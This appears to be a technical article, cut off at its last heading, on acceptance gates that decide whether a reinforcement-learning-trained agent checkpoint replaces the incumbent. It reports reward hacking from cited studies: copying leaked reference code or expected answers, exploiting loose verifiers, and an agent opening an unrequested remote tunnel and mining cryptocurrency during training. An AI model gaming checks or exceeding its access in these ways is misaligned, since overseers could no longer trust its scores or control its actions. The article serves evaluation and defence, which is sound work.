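# Acceptance gates for reinforcement-learning post-training: held-out success with limits on invalid actions, loops, timeout gaming and verifier disagreement

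## Why a rising success curve is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, in a stage called post-training. Much of this training now aims to produce *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, calling tools and reading the results before choosing what to do next.

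Developers must decide whether a newly trained version of an agent should replace the one in use. The training curve, which plots the average score against the number of training steps, is the most convenient evidence, but it is weak. The algorithm only tries to raise that score, and some ways of raising it leave the agent no better at its job. An *acceptance gate* is a rule that developers set before they see the results. It lets the new version replace the old one only if the new version succeeds more often on unfamiliar tasks and several kinds of bad behaviour have not become more common.

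### How an agent earns its score

Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a program. The *policy* is the model under training, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. It writes the action as text, such as a command to run the program's tests. The *harness*, software that connects the model to its environment, parses that text, runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output. An *episode* is one whole attempt, which ends when the policy submits a final answer, an error stops it or time runs out. A *training verifier* then checks the result, and its verdict determines the *reward*. The verifier may be a set of tests, a comparison with a known answer or a second language model acting as judge.

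*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's technical report on an agent model called ROME, divides reinforcement learning into three stages. In the rollout stage, the policy produces episodes. In the reward stage, each episode receives a single numerical score. In the training stage, the algorithm uses the episodes and their scores to update the weights of the model, which then produces the next round of episodes.

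One number for a whole episode is a coarse signal. He, Wang and Li (2026), of the ROLL team that builds Alibaba's training software, contrast this with the simpler case in which a model gives one answer and gets its reward immediately. An agent's reward comes after a long chain of decisions, and a passing verdict rewards every action in the chain, including the pointless ones.

The verdict can also be wrong. Roughly 40% of the ROLL team's early machine-written tasks were false positives with incomplete or incorrect test scripts, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' condensed version of the team's post. In response, the team discarded any task whose reference solution failed the tests or that an agent could pass without doing anything meaningful.

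A policy trained against a flawed verifier will tend to exploit the flaws. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. Well-known examples listed in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) include a boat-racing agent that circled to collect checkpoint points and a Tetris player that paused the game to avoid losing. Both agents followed the rules and did what the score rewarded, but the score was a poor description of what the designers wanted.

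Training software regularly saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*. Here, the *incumbent* is the checkpoint now in use, and the *candidate* is its proposed replacement.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which score and ability came apart, with numbers at each stage. The agent, built on a small model, answered questions by sending queries to a search tool and reading the passages that came back. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

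$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A$$

$F_1$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. $G$, for grounding, measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. $C$ counts tool calls, $D$ penalises duplicate or near-duplicate queries, and $A$ penalises malformed tool calls. The weights $w$ set how much each term matters. Every term after the first is meant to discourage a specific bad behaviour, such as guessing from memory or making too many search requests.

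This worked at first. At step 500 the training score was rising, and the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of questions outside the training set, averaged over the test sets. By step 1000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%, a loss of roughly a quarter. Grounding was about 88% and the agent was making about one query, so on the training dashboard it would have looked well sourced, economical and improving.

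The sum allowed this because each term added to the reward independently. To use invented figures, if $w_g$ is 0.5 and the policy raises its grounding from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward goes up by 0.20. If $F_1$ also drops by 0.07, the reward is still 0.13 higher than before, so the algorithm reinforces the change.

The problem is worst on hard questions. Verma's runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and its relatives, which generate a group of attempts at the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. When every attempt is wrong, $F_1$ is at or near zero for all of them, so their scores differ only in grounding, efficiency and formatting. The algorithm then reinforces the wrong answers that do best on those measures. A reward for correctness alone would produce no update from a group of equally wrong answers.

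Changing the weights would affect which mix of behavioural points is easiest to collect, but there would still be an easy mix. Verma eventually addressed this by scaling the behavioural terms in proportion to correctness.

Around step 1302 the run broke down altogether. The agent's outputs grew until they ran into the maximum length and the software cut them off. Truncation was a natural suspect, since an agent that never reaches its final answer cannot get it right. Verma doubled the maximum length, and the collapse came back at step 1416. A longer limit changes where the text stops. It does nothing about which episodes score higher than others, and that comparison is what drives the updates. The order of events also counts against truncation as the root cause, because exact match had already fallen by step 1000, some 300 steps before the outputs ballooned. (Verma's prose dates the split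 between reward and accuracy to step 1302. The timeline in the same chapter puts it at step 1000 or earlier, and the figures support the timeline.)

The failed fix rules out one rival explanation, but others remain, so it doesn't prove Verma's conclusion that the structure of the reward was to blame. In a catalogue of failures, Verma attributes the same pattern of rising reward and falling held-out quality to a training setup that lets the policy move too far from its starting point. Verma also tested the additive reward again in a later series of comparisons, and that run did not break down, though its results were worse and declining. The additive reward therefore seems to explain the loss of accuracy well but the final breakdown less well.

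This is also one author's account of a small-scale project on one or a few GPUs, and the timeline gives no error bars or sample sizes with the two accuracy figures. The mechanism, which anyone can check by hand, matters more here than the exact size of the drop.

### Earlier and later evidence

It is well established that a measured reward can keep rising while true performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a large scoring model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept climbing while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), gave agents faulty rewards in simulated settings such as traffic control. They found that more capable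 agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, sometimes changing abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

Later work examines when reward hacking starts in present-day language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a bias in the scoring so that the biased score can be compared with a clean one. It dates the onset of hacking to when two signs appear together: a widening average gap between the two scores, and a growing share of high-scoring outputs that contain the known shortcut. Requiring both is sensible because a gap alone could come from noise in either score, and a shortcut that appears in a few outputs may not be what earned the reward.

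Ordinary developers have no clean score, so they have to approximate one for shortcuts that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the evidence of hacking has shifted from surface oddities to strategies that adapt to the evaluator, so simple anomaly counts are insufficient. This applies directly to any gate that relies on counting bad actions.

### Reward, alarm and gate

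A developer can use the same measurement in three different ways, and one example from Verma's book, the rate of malformed tool calls, covers all three.

When the reward penalizes malformed calls, every weight update pushes the policy towards making fewer of them. An agent can do this by learning the correct format or by calling tools less often. Kiskemper, Kone and colleagues (2026) propose a reward that penalizes malformed calls and repeating an action when nothing has changed, in *Process RL*, a hackathon project on agents that work in a computer terminal. They did not complete the full training run, so it is unknown whether the penalties help.

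As an *alarm*, the rate is a line on a dashboard that somebody watches during training. Verma lists it among five such signals. The others are:

- the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words;
- the mean and spread of the reward;
- the drift from the starting model;
- the size of the weight updates.

In Verma's experience, most failed runs show up on these panels 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. An alarm can be crude because a false alarm wastes only an engineer's afternoon. When the problem is real, the team stops the run or returns to an earlier checkpoint.

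When used for *acceptance*, the rate helps decide whether to promote a finished candidate. Verma would not promote a checkpoint with parse errors much above 5%. A crude measurement is harmful here, because a false alarm rejects a good model and a miss puts a bad one into service. The measurement therefore needs a fixed definition, fresh episodes and a threshold that nobody adjusts after seeing the result. Its main advantage is that it isn't used to update the weights, so training doesn't optimise against it directly. A team can still optimise against the gate by hand if it submits twenty candidates and keeps whichever one passes.

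The survey makes a similar distinction. How well a detection signal works, and how easily a policy can defeat it, depend on whether training optimises against the signal, the signal serves as a fixed filter, or investigators use it after the fact. A low rate of malformed calls therefore means less when the policy has trained under a penalty for them, because the agent may handle its tools well or may only have learned to avoid the penalty.

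Training metrics can miss unsafe behaviour that a team did not think to measure. *Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of such behaviour during ROME's training came from a cloud firewall, which flagged attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a break-in or a misconfiguration, but when they matched the firewall's timestamps to training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address. No task had requested any of this, and the training curves had not prompted the investigation.

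### The gate in words

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that need not improve but must not get worse by more than a set amount. That amount is the *non-inferiority margin*, which developers choose in advance. The gate accepts a candidate only if its held-out success is higher than the incumbent's and none of four guardrail metrics has worsened beyond its margin. The five measures do different jobs:

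- **Held-out success**, the share of episodes solved on tasks that training never used, shows whether the agent's gains carry over to new work.
- **Invalid actions**, which the harness or environment cannot parse, cannot execute or does not allow, reveal a policy that is losing its command of its tools or pushing at its limits.
- **Loops**, runs of repeated or near-identical actions that no longer change anything, reveal an agent that fails to notice it is stuck.
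- **Timeout gaming**, gaining reward or a better score from the way time or step limits are handled, catches improvements that would vanish under different bookkeeping.
- **Verifier disagreement**, the share of episodes on which two verifiers give different verdicts, catches success that depends on who is marking.

Held-out success alone would have been enough to reject Verma's step-1000 checkpoint, which scored 6.9 points lower than the step-500 checkpoint. The guardrails might well not have triggered, since an agent that makes about one query has little opportunity to loop, and the reward already penalised malformed calls.

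Guardrails are needed for a different failure, in which held-out success is misleading too. Verma could see the drop because exact match on held-out questions was a different measure from the reward. But teams that train coding agents often score held-out tasks with the same kind of tests that supplied the reward, so a trick that passes the tests on training tasks without solving them may also work on new tasks. Held-out success then rises along with the training curve, and both overstate how well the model solves the tasks. The gate therefore also uses a *reference verifier*, a separate and usually stronger check that never supplies the reward.

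The DeepLearning.AI lecture *rl promotion rules (go no go)* gives an example of what such a check can find. A model writes code for a search interface. The reward model passes the code as relevant and fluent, and the unit tests pass because it runs. A separate version check fails it because it relies on a deprecated function and doesn't specify which version it needs.

An average success rate also hides changes in behavior. A candidate may solve two more tasks in a hundred while issuing twice as many forbidden commands. People should decide openly whether that trade is worth making, but they won't know about it if they see only the success rate.

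### The nearest published gates

No published source appears to state this rule, with rising held-out success and these four guardrails, as a single gate. Its parts are in use separately, and the closest relative is a promotion table in Verma's book. A checkpoint there must pass seven conditions:

1. Its held-out score must beat the base model's by more than the variation between repeated runs.
2. The evaluation must contain at least 500 samples. (Verma had seen a 36-sample evaluation change its ranking when expanded to 500.)
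3. The base model's score must come from the same evaluation script, with no borrowing from public leaderboards.
4. Entropy should stay above a floor, though a breach on its own only triggers further tests.
5. The reward must still vary between attempts at the same task.
6. Drift from the reference model must stay below a ceiling drawn from earlier stable runs.
7. Formatting and tool-parse errors must stay near or below 5%, measured with prompts laid out as they were in training.

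The entropy condition is lenient because Verma had runs in which entropy fell low while held-out results were still climbing, and an automatic veto would have rejected them. But the conditions on entropy, reward variation and drift concern the state of the training process and are weak evidence of how the agent behaves, since a policy can meet all three and still repeat the same failing command forty times.

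Verma's table also requires a candidate to beat the *base* model, the one from before training, whereas the gate compares it with the incumbent. If the search model had answered 15% of the questions correctly before training, the step-1000 checkpoint, at 19.9%, would have met the table's held-out condition despite being clearly worse than the checkpoint from 500 steps earlier.

The ROLL team comes closer on behaviour. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the team continuously tracks success rates for each task, tool successes and failures, repeated tool-call loops and the frequency of different commands. If any of these spikes suddenly, the team rolls training back or removes the offending task. These are the right quantities, but the team uses them as alarms, and the account gives no thresholds and no fixed test set. Spike detection could miss a loop rate that rises a little every hundred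 steps. The team's summary on ROLL Team's *Elite RL Research Team* page describes its methods as "not presented as best practices or final solutions".

| Measure | Promotion table in Verma | ROLL team's monitoring, from Baobao Algorithm Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | Must beat the base model on at least 500 samples | Success rate per task during training |
| Invalid actions | Parse errors near or below 5% | Tool failures; spikes lead to rollback or task removal |
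| Loops | No condition | Repeated calls; spikes lead to rollback or task removal |
| Timeout gaming | No condition | Timeouts noted as a failure, not as a way to gain score |
| Verifier disagreement | No condition | Checks on test scripts before training only |

The ROME report gives another reason to count bad actions on fresh episodes. Its training pipeline discards and replaces episodes with repeated illegal tool calls or environment faults. This keeps misleading signals out of the weight updates, but any average over the remaining episodes makes the policy look better than it is, because the filter has removed some of its worst behaviour.

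Other published rules follow the gate's logic but use different measures. The DeepLearning.AI lecture proposes an overall quality threshold, no regression on selected groups of tasks, and separate limits on safety, formatting, tool use and cost. It presents these as a teaching example and reports no results for them. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) accepts a change only if accuracy rises by a set margin on the current batch of tasks and falls by no more than a set tolerance on any recent batch. This rule has nearly the same form as a gate with guardrails, but its guardrails all measure accuracy, and the candidate is an edit to the harness instead of a newly trained policy.

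In *LLM-ALSO* (2026), which concerns teams of cooperating agents, a language model proposes changes to the reward. Training then branches from one checkpoint, with the change in some branches and without it in another, a precaution that the others lack. A fixed rule adopts the change only if it beats the unchanged branch without unstable or short-lived gains. The unchanged branch matters when testing a training method because more training often helps by itself. A comparison with the old checkpoint would credit the new method with progress that the old method would have made anyway.

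## Measuring success on held-out tasks

A rise in held-out success is weaker evidence of improved ability when the held-out tasks share a file layout, harness or verifier with the training tasks. An exploit learned in training that relies on any of these may also work on the held-out tasks.

### What a test can hold out

The simplest choice is to hold out individual tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent on about 6,000 bug-fixing tasks and kept 400 from the same dataset for testing. This catches memorisation, since knowing the fixes to the training bugs doesn't help fix new ones.

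While preparing the data, the team ran the starting model four times on each task and discarded the tasks it solved every time, because they offer little to learn from. A test set filtered this way contains few tasks that the starting model could reliably solve, so it can't show whether training has made the model forget how to solve them, and an acceptance test therefore needs some easy tasks too.

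Testing on new tasks also fails to reveal exploits that work throughout an environment. In the same project, agents sometimes obtained the reference source code instead of fixing the bug, either from version history left in the environment or by downloading it. The weakness lay in how the environments were set up, so a new task from the same dataset would have it too. *Maco-RL* (2026) also reports that models recovered finished code from version history or stray copies, both during training and on the public benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench.

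To put invented numbers on this, suppose a policy honestly solves a share $s$ of the tasks, and an exploit earns it a pass on a share $x$ of the rest. Its score is

$$\text{score} = s + (1 - s)\,x$$

If $s$ stays at 0.40 while $x$ grows from 0 to 0.30, the score rises from 40% to 58%. If the exploit works equally well on the held-out tasks, the held-out score rises by the same 18 points, even though the policy is no better at the job.

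Holding out a whole family of tasks is stricter. He and colleagues trained on artificial bugs inserted into working programs, but also tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The score rose from 41.8% to 56.4%, which is better evidence of general repair skill than a gain on more artificial bugs would be. A new family gives less protection against exploits, because it can have leaks of its own, as *Maco-RL* found with SWE-bench Verified, and because a policy can carry over a habit of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, models that learned to hack in one environment also did so on two outside sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, though less often on the harder LeetCode problems.

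If the test environment is built differently from the training environment, with no leftover history, stray copies or open network, $x$ drops towards zero there, and a policy that relied on the exploit loses those points. This only works for leaks that someone has thought to close.

The harness can change while the tasks stay the same. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the harness into five components: the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of the observations, the handling of past context and the workflow. They made three versions of each, which gave $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. They trained a small model with one of these, then tested it on 18 others and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is outside the set. On one benchmark of general computer tasks, the model's average over the 18 harnesses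 rose from 18.1% to 37.3%, but its score under Claude Code rose only from 33.9% to 39.0%. On a harder benchmark, it gained 3 points on the 18 harnesses and lost 1 under Claude Code. That loss is too small to count as harm, but much of the improvement apparently consisted of learning to work with the researchers' own style of harness.

Comparisons in percentage points can exaggerate this. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a gain of 13.5 points on the training harness but only 3.3 and 4.6 on two unfamiliar ones. The starting scores were very different, and relative to them the gains are 42%, 29% and 38%. Other results do point to a real dependence on the training harness. *Orchard* (2026) found that coding agents' skills were tightly bound to the tool format and conventions of the harness they had trained on. In *Harness-S* (2026), training used several related harnesses. The advantage persisted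 on outside harnesses, but scores there were lower.

A gate needs to test the agent in unfamiliar harnesses if customers will connect it to their own tools. Poor transfer is no reason to reject an agent that will only ever run in one harness. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report from the developer IQuest Research, describes a model that made 35 faulty tool calls in one long task because the tools' names and parameters differed from those it knew. The team changed the training data and tested the new checkpoint on familiar and held-out tool formats.

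None of these separations helps if the verifier accepts wrong answers, so the gate also has a reference verifier. *Countdown-Code* likewise tracked a true reward separately from the check that the models trained on.

### Running the comparison

Once the team has chosen the test tasks, the measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the evaluation script, the harness version, the verifier, the sampling settings and the limits on time, steps and text length.
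2. Run both the incumbent and the candidate afresh under those conditions, resetting the environment before every attempt.
3. Have each of them attempt every task several times.
4. Record a result for every episode that starts, including those that crash.
5. Average the results within each task, and then across tasks.

With $N$ tasks, $m$ attempts at each, and $y_{ij}$ equal to 1 if attempt $j$ at task $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, held-out success is

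$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}$$

The first two steps matter because changing the settings can move a score more than training does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested one coding model at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. With the same weights and harness, it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A team that changed the temperature between the incumbent's test and the candidate's could make an 11-point improvement appear where there was none, or hide a real one. The same risk justifies Verma's rule against borrowed scores. The results table in *IQuest-Q1* uses published scores for rival models where they exist and the team's own runs elsewhere, which is reasonable for a survey but unsuitable for a gate.

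Repeated attempts are necessary because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, because the software that runs the model is not perfectly repeatable and small early differences grow into different strategies. A 3-point gain measured with one run of each checkpoint may therefore be due to chance.

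The team must also decide in advance how to combine the attempts. One agent in that study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The at-least-once rate can rise just because a policy has become less consistent. Suppose one policy always solves task A and never solves task B, while another solves each half the time. Both succeed on 50% of attempts. Given three attempts, the first solves 50% of tasks at least once and the second $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. The average over attempts is the safer measure for a gate, unless users will get several tries and have a way to recognise a successful one.

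*ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training software, gives useful rules for counting results. Agent mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets all count as failures. Evaluators may repeat an attempt only when the infrastructure broke, must keep the broken attempt on record, and may not drop a task that stays unavailable. An agent that solves 200 of 500 tasks scores 40%, but excluding 50 failures as "invalid runs" would raise its score to 44.4%.

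Infrastructure faults can be hard to distinguish from agent failures. For example, if an agent crashes the environment by filling the computer's memory, that counts as the agent's failure. The rule for classifying faults needs to be written in advance, and someone who doesn't know which checkpoint is which needs to apply it to both. Episodes that hit a time limit raise further problems because agents can exploit the limit.

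Repeated attempts with one checkpoint measure only that checkpoint. To show that a training *method* is better, a team has to train with it more than once, because results could differ between runs. The *ThunderSync* protocol uses three separate training runs for this purpose.

### A verifier that proved the wrong thing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer specifies what the code must do, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove that the code meets the specification. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used this checker as the verifier for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Code that passed the proof received a reward of 1, code that compiled but failed the proof received 0.1, and everything else, including code that tampered with the specification, received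 0. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for validation.

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430, best on validation | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500, final | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan attributes the final divergence to overfitting, with the policy adapting to its particular training tasks. That is plausible, but the drop from 0.581 to 0.539 is weak evidence on its own. Each validation score comes from one attempt at each of 265 tasks, so its standard error is about 0.03. Step 430 also had the highest score of roughly a hundred validation checks, so that score was probably inflated by chance. Validation reward was also lower than training reward on average over the whole run, which is better evidence of overfitting.

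The average reward also differs from the success rate, because code that merely compiles earns 0.1. An average of 0.581 could mean that anywhere from 53% to 58% of the programs passed the proof, and an average of 0.539 could mean 49% to 54%. Tan warns that aggregate reward "conflates several behaviors", including writing valid code, meeting the intended specification and exploiting quirks of the prompt.

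To see which of these the model had learned, Tan read its logged answers to five validation tasks. Some specifications were so loose that a constant satisfied them, and the model returned a constant. Others came with a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny's proofs were valid in both cases. The validation tasks were new to the model, but they came from the same source as the training tasks and had the same faults, so the same shortcuts raised the held-out score. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from these shortcuts.

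Tan then used a language model to screen a larger pool of 2,334 tasks for faithful specifications, leaked answers and difficulty, kept 1,149, and trained again. The best held-out reward was 0.247. The new tasks were also harder and the answer format had changed, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure the effect of the earlier cheating.

The thesis also makes a comparison that no gate should accept. Its abstract reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1% when the model could revise its code after seeing the checker's errors. The first figure is the average reward, including partial credit, for a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt. The second is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts. The larger model's success rate per attempt was about 10%. Tan acknowledges in the chapter that several things changed at once, but someone who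 read only the abstract would credit the whole gain to the training.

### When the held-out score is false

A test can follow the whole procedure and still give a false score if the agent can reach the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that improve an agent by automatically rewriting its instructions. In early runs, the agents worked in folders that still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers, which they found and repeated. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases, but 68.1% in a clean sandbox with the old files gone and no tools available. Across six test sets, the exploited runs all scored 100%, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. These systems did not use reinforcement learning, but the same problem could affect any agent with access to files.

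Some of the 31.9-point difference that Wahi treats as inflation may instead have come from losing tools that could have had honest uses, because the sandbox removed the agents' tools as well as the answers. The figures also come from single runs, although repeating a run usually changed the result by one case at most. Neither point casts doubt on the cheating itself, which is visible in the agents' recorded reasoning.

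The copying was discovered by accident, because one of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer that treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent that gave it must have seen the key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score. This catches copying by any route, unless the agent copies selectively and doesn't copy the planted answer.

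Scoring software can produce a false result without any cheating by the agent. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser replaced a model's grading instructions with a meaningless placeholder. The scoring script could no longer read the model's output, so it silently filled in a rating of 3 out of 5 every time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original model's ratings were, so the selection rule promoted the broken version. If the script had counted unreadable output as a failure, the selection rule would have rejected that version.

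In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking in recorded agent runs on three public benchmarks. Human reviewers found it in 314 of 456 runs (69%), including failed attempts that never affected a score. This percentage does not measure how often agents cheat, because the team drew the 456 from more than 31,000 public runs, kept only those with complete records, and included exploits that people had deliberately elicited. Checks by the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, supplied 383 of the runs. For the other two benchmarks, the reviewers examined 73 of the 31,482 available runs and confirmed hacking in 62. That is 85% of the examined runs and 0.2% of the available ones, and the true rate probably lies between the two.

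*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that a reward-hacking rate means little unless readers also know what was counted, what opportunity the agent had to inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, what rule decided whether something was a hack, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It also advises against pooling different kinds of hacking into one rate, and the 69% figure pools them.

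Zheng and colleagues sorted the exploits into seven categories and asked which common security measures would have prevented each one. In four of the categories, running the verifier in a separate environment from the agent would have blocked the exploits in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. No isolation measure helped with the two categories in which the verifier itself was at fault, either because it passed runs when something broke or because its criteria were too weak.

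In one task in the study, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent developed a method using the records, while another found the answers published online and copied them into the required format. Both received full reward, and even a perfect check of their answers could not have distinguished them. The agent's transcript may not be enough to identify such cases either. A language model given the task, the transcript and the result classified only 36% of a sample of 40 runs correctly. BenchShield's system, which also uses records from the surrounding infrastructure, was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict, though on a different set of runs.

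Even a clean held-out score does not show whether the agent passed its tasks in ten sensible steps or after two hundred failed and repeated commands.

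## Counting invalid actions and repeated loops

Both measures come from the harness's log, which lists every call the agent made and its result. A team must first decide which entries are errors, which repetitions are pointless and what to divide the totals by. Any of these decisions can change whether a candidate passes.

### Four kinds of invalid action

An invalid action can be any of four things:

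- A *malformed call* is text that the harness can't parse, such as a command with a missing bracket.
- A *missing-tool call* parses correctly but names a tool or an argument that doesn't exist.
- A *failed call* reaches a real tool, which returns an error because, say, the file isn't there.
- A *forbidden call* could run but breaks a rule, for example by paying someone the user never named.

Malformed and missing-tool calls are mistakes in using the interface, and an agent should make very few of them in a harness it knows.

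Failed calls are harder to judge, because trying something is often the easiest way to find out whether it works. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, trained a small model to control robot arms by writing Python code. In one recorded episode, the agent lowered the gripper towards a block and the arm hit its force limit 23 mm too high. The agent backed off, closed the gripper and caught nothing. It then turned the gripper by 45 degrees, came down more slowly and lifted the block. The failed call in the log led to a grasp that worked, and the agent used the same grasp on the next block.

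A command's exit code does not reliably show whether the command failed. The search program grep returns a nonzero code, the usual sign of an error, when it runs correctly but finds no match. A test suite does the same when it finds the bug the agent was looking for. Neither case should count as an invalid action.

A forbidden call has no such defence. If it runs, the agent may learn from it at someone else's expense, and if the harness blocks it, the agent learns only that the rule is enforced. A gate should therefore count the four kinds of invalid call separately. Malformed and missing-tool calls can share a small margin, while forbidden calls need one at or near zero. Failed calls can have a looser margin, since a loop detector will catch an agent that keeps repeating the same one.

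Logs should also record why a call was malformed. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent runs training experiments and diagnoses the results. In one experiment on programming problems, 352 of 700 sampled answers failed a strict format check because they closed neither their reasoning nor their code. All 352 were at least 18,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), close to the limit of 20,480. The software was apparently cutting the model off before it could finish, so the team raised the limit before changing the reward. If the log had recorded all 352 only as "format errors", the engineers would have worked on the wrong problem.

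The rate of malformed calls may also rise too late to serve as a warning. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training algorithms on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Two of the algorithms improved fastest at first, in both success and correct formatting. Around step 130 both runs collapsed, and both measures dropped sharply. A checkpoint saved shortly before that could have scored well on both.

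### Repairs that hide errors

Many harnesses fix small mistakes before running a call. They might add a missing bracket, match a misspelt tool name to the nearest real one or retry a failed call. This helps users, but if the log keeps only the repaired version, the invalid-action rate includes only the mistakes the harness couldn't fix.

Suppose the incumbent makes 4 malformed calls in every 100 and the candidate makes 12, and the harness repairs nine out of ten malformed calls without logging them. The logged error rates are then 0.4% and 1.2%. With a margin of one percentage point, the candidate passes, although it is three times as likely as the incumbent to make a malformed call.

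The robot harness in *CaPtain* includes repairs of this sort for some benchmarks. On one of them, a motion call that doesn't specify an arm goes to the arm nearer the target, and the harness tries a tilted approach if the arm can't reach the requested position. On another, it automatically retries failed grasps. Fan and colleagues disclose these changes, which are reasonable ways to adapt to new robots. But counting errors only after the retry would miss the first failure.

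The remedy is to save the agent's raw text and record whether the harness ran it as written, repaired it or rejected it. Repaired calls then count as invalid, even though the episode continues normally.

The log also has to record individual calls, because an agent that writes code can put many of them into one turn. During training, the robot agent packed more motion calls into each turn. In episodes that failed, the average went from 0.78 calls per turn to 1.39, and in those that succeeded it went from 0.69 to 1.05. The 60-turn limit did not restrain this increase. If an agent wrote a Python loop that repeated a failing command fifty times, a log of turns would show only one action.

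### What to divide by

The obvious rate, invalid calls divided by all calls, falls when an agent adds pointless valid calls. If an agent makes 10 calls and one is invalid, the rate is 10%. If it makes the same calls plus ten pointless valid ones, the rate drops to 1 in 20, or 5%, even though the agent has become worse.

Something similar can happen without any intention to game the measure. Verma found that the search agent, when trained without rewards for its behaviour, began *tool-call spamming*, sending many redundant or barely different queries without answering any better. Each query may be valid, so spamming can lower the per-call error rate. Verma describes the pattern but gives no query counts. The run rewarded for correctness alone ended around step 600. A run that removed only the penalty for extra searches stopped around step 250, too early to show whether that penalty prevents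 spamming.

Other denominators are less prone to dilution but miss other problems. The table gives invented results for four policies that each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| Policy | Calls | Invalid calls | Tasks solved | Invalid share of calls | Episodes with an invalid call | Invalid calls per episode | Invalid calls per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one error in every episode | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
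| Padded with pointless valid calls | 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% | 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same errors, packed into 5 episodes | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gives up early | 300 | 30 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The share of episodes with at least one invalid call is immune to padding, but it treats one error and twenty errors alike. It also rises with the length of the episode. If each call has a 1% chance of being invalid, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in $n$ calls is

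$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which is about 10% for 10 calls and 39% for 50. A candidate that takes on longer work would look more careless on this measure even if it had the same error rate on each call.

The average number of invalid calls per episode detects both the padding and the packed errors, but an agent can lower it by giving up. Dividing total invalid calls by the number of solved tasks reveals this behavior. However, that ratio is awkward as a guardrail because it changes whenever success does, and it is undefined if the agent solves nothing.

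For a gate, the average count per episode is probably the best main measure of malformed and missing-tool calls, since held-out success already penalises quitting. For forbidden calls, the share of episodes containing at least one matters more, because a single unauthorised payment makes an episode unacceptable. The per-call rate still helps show what changed.

### Success without a forbidden call

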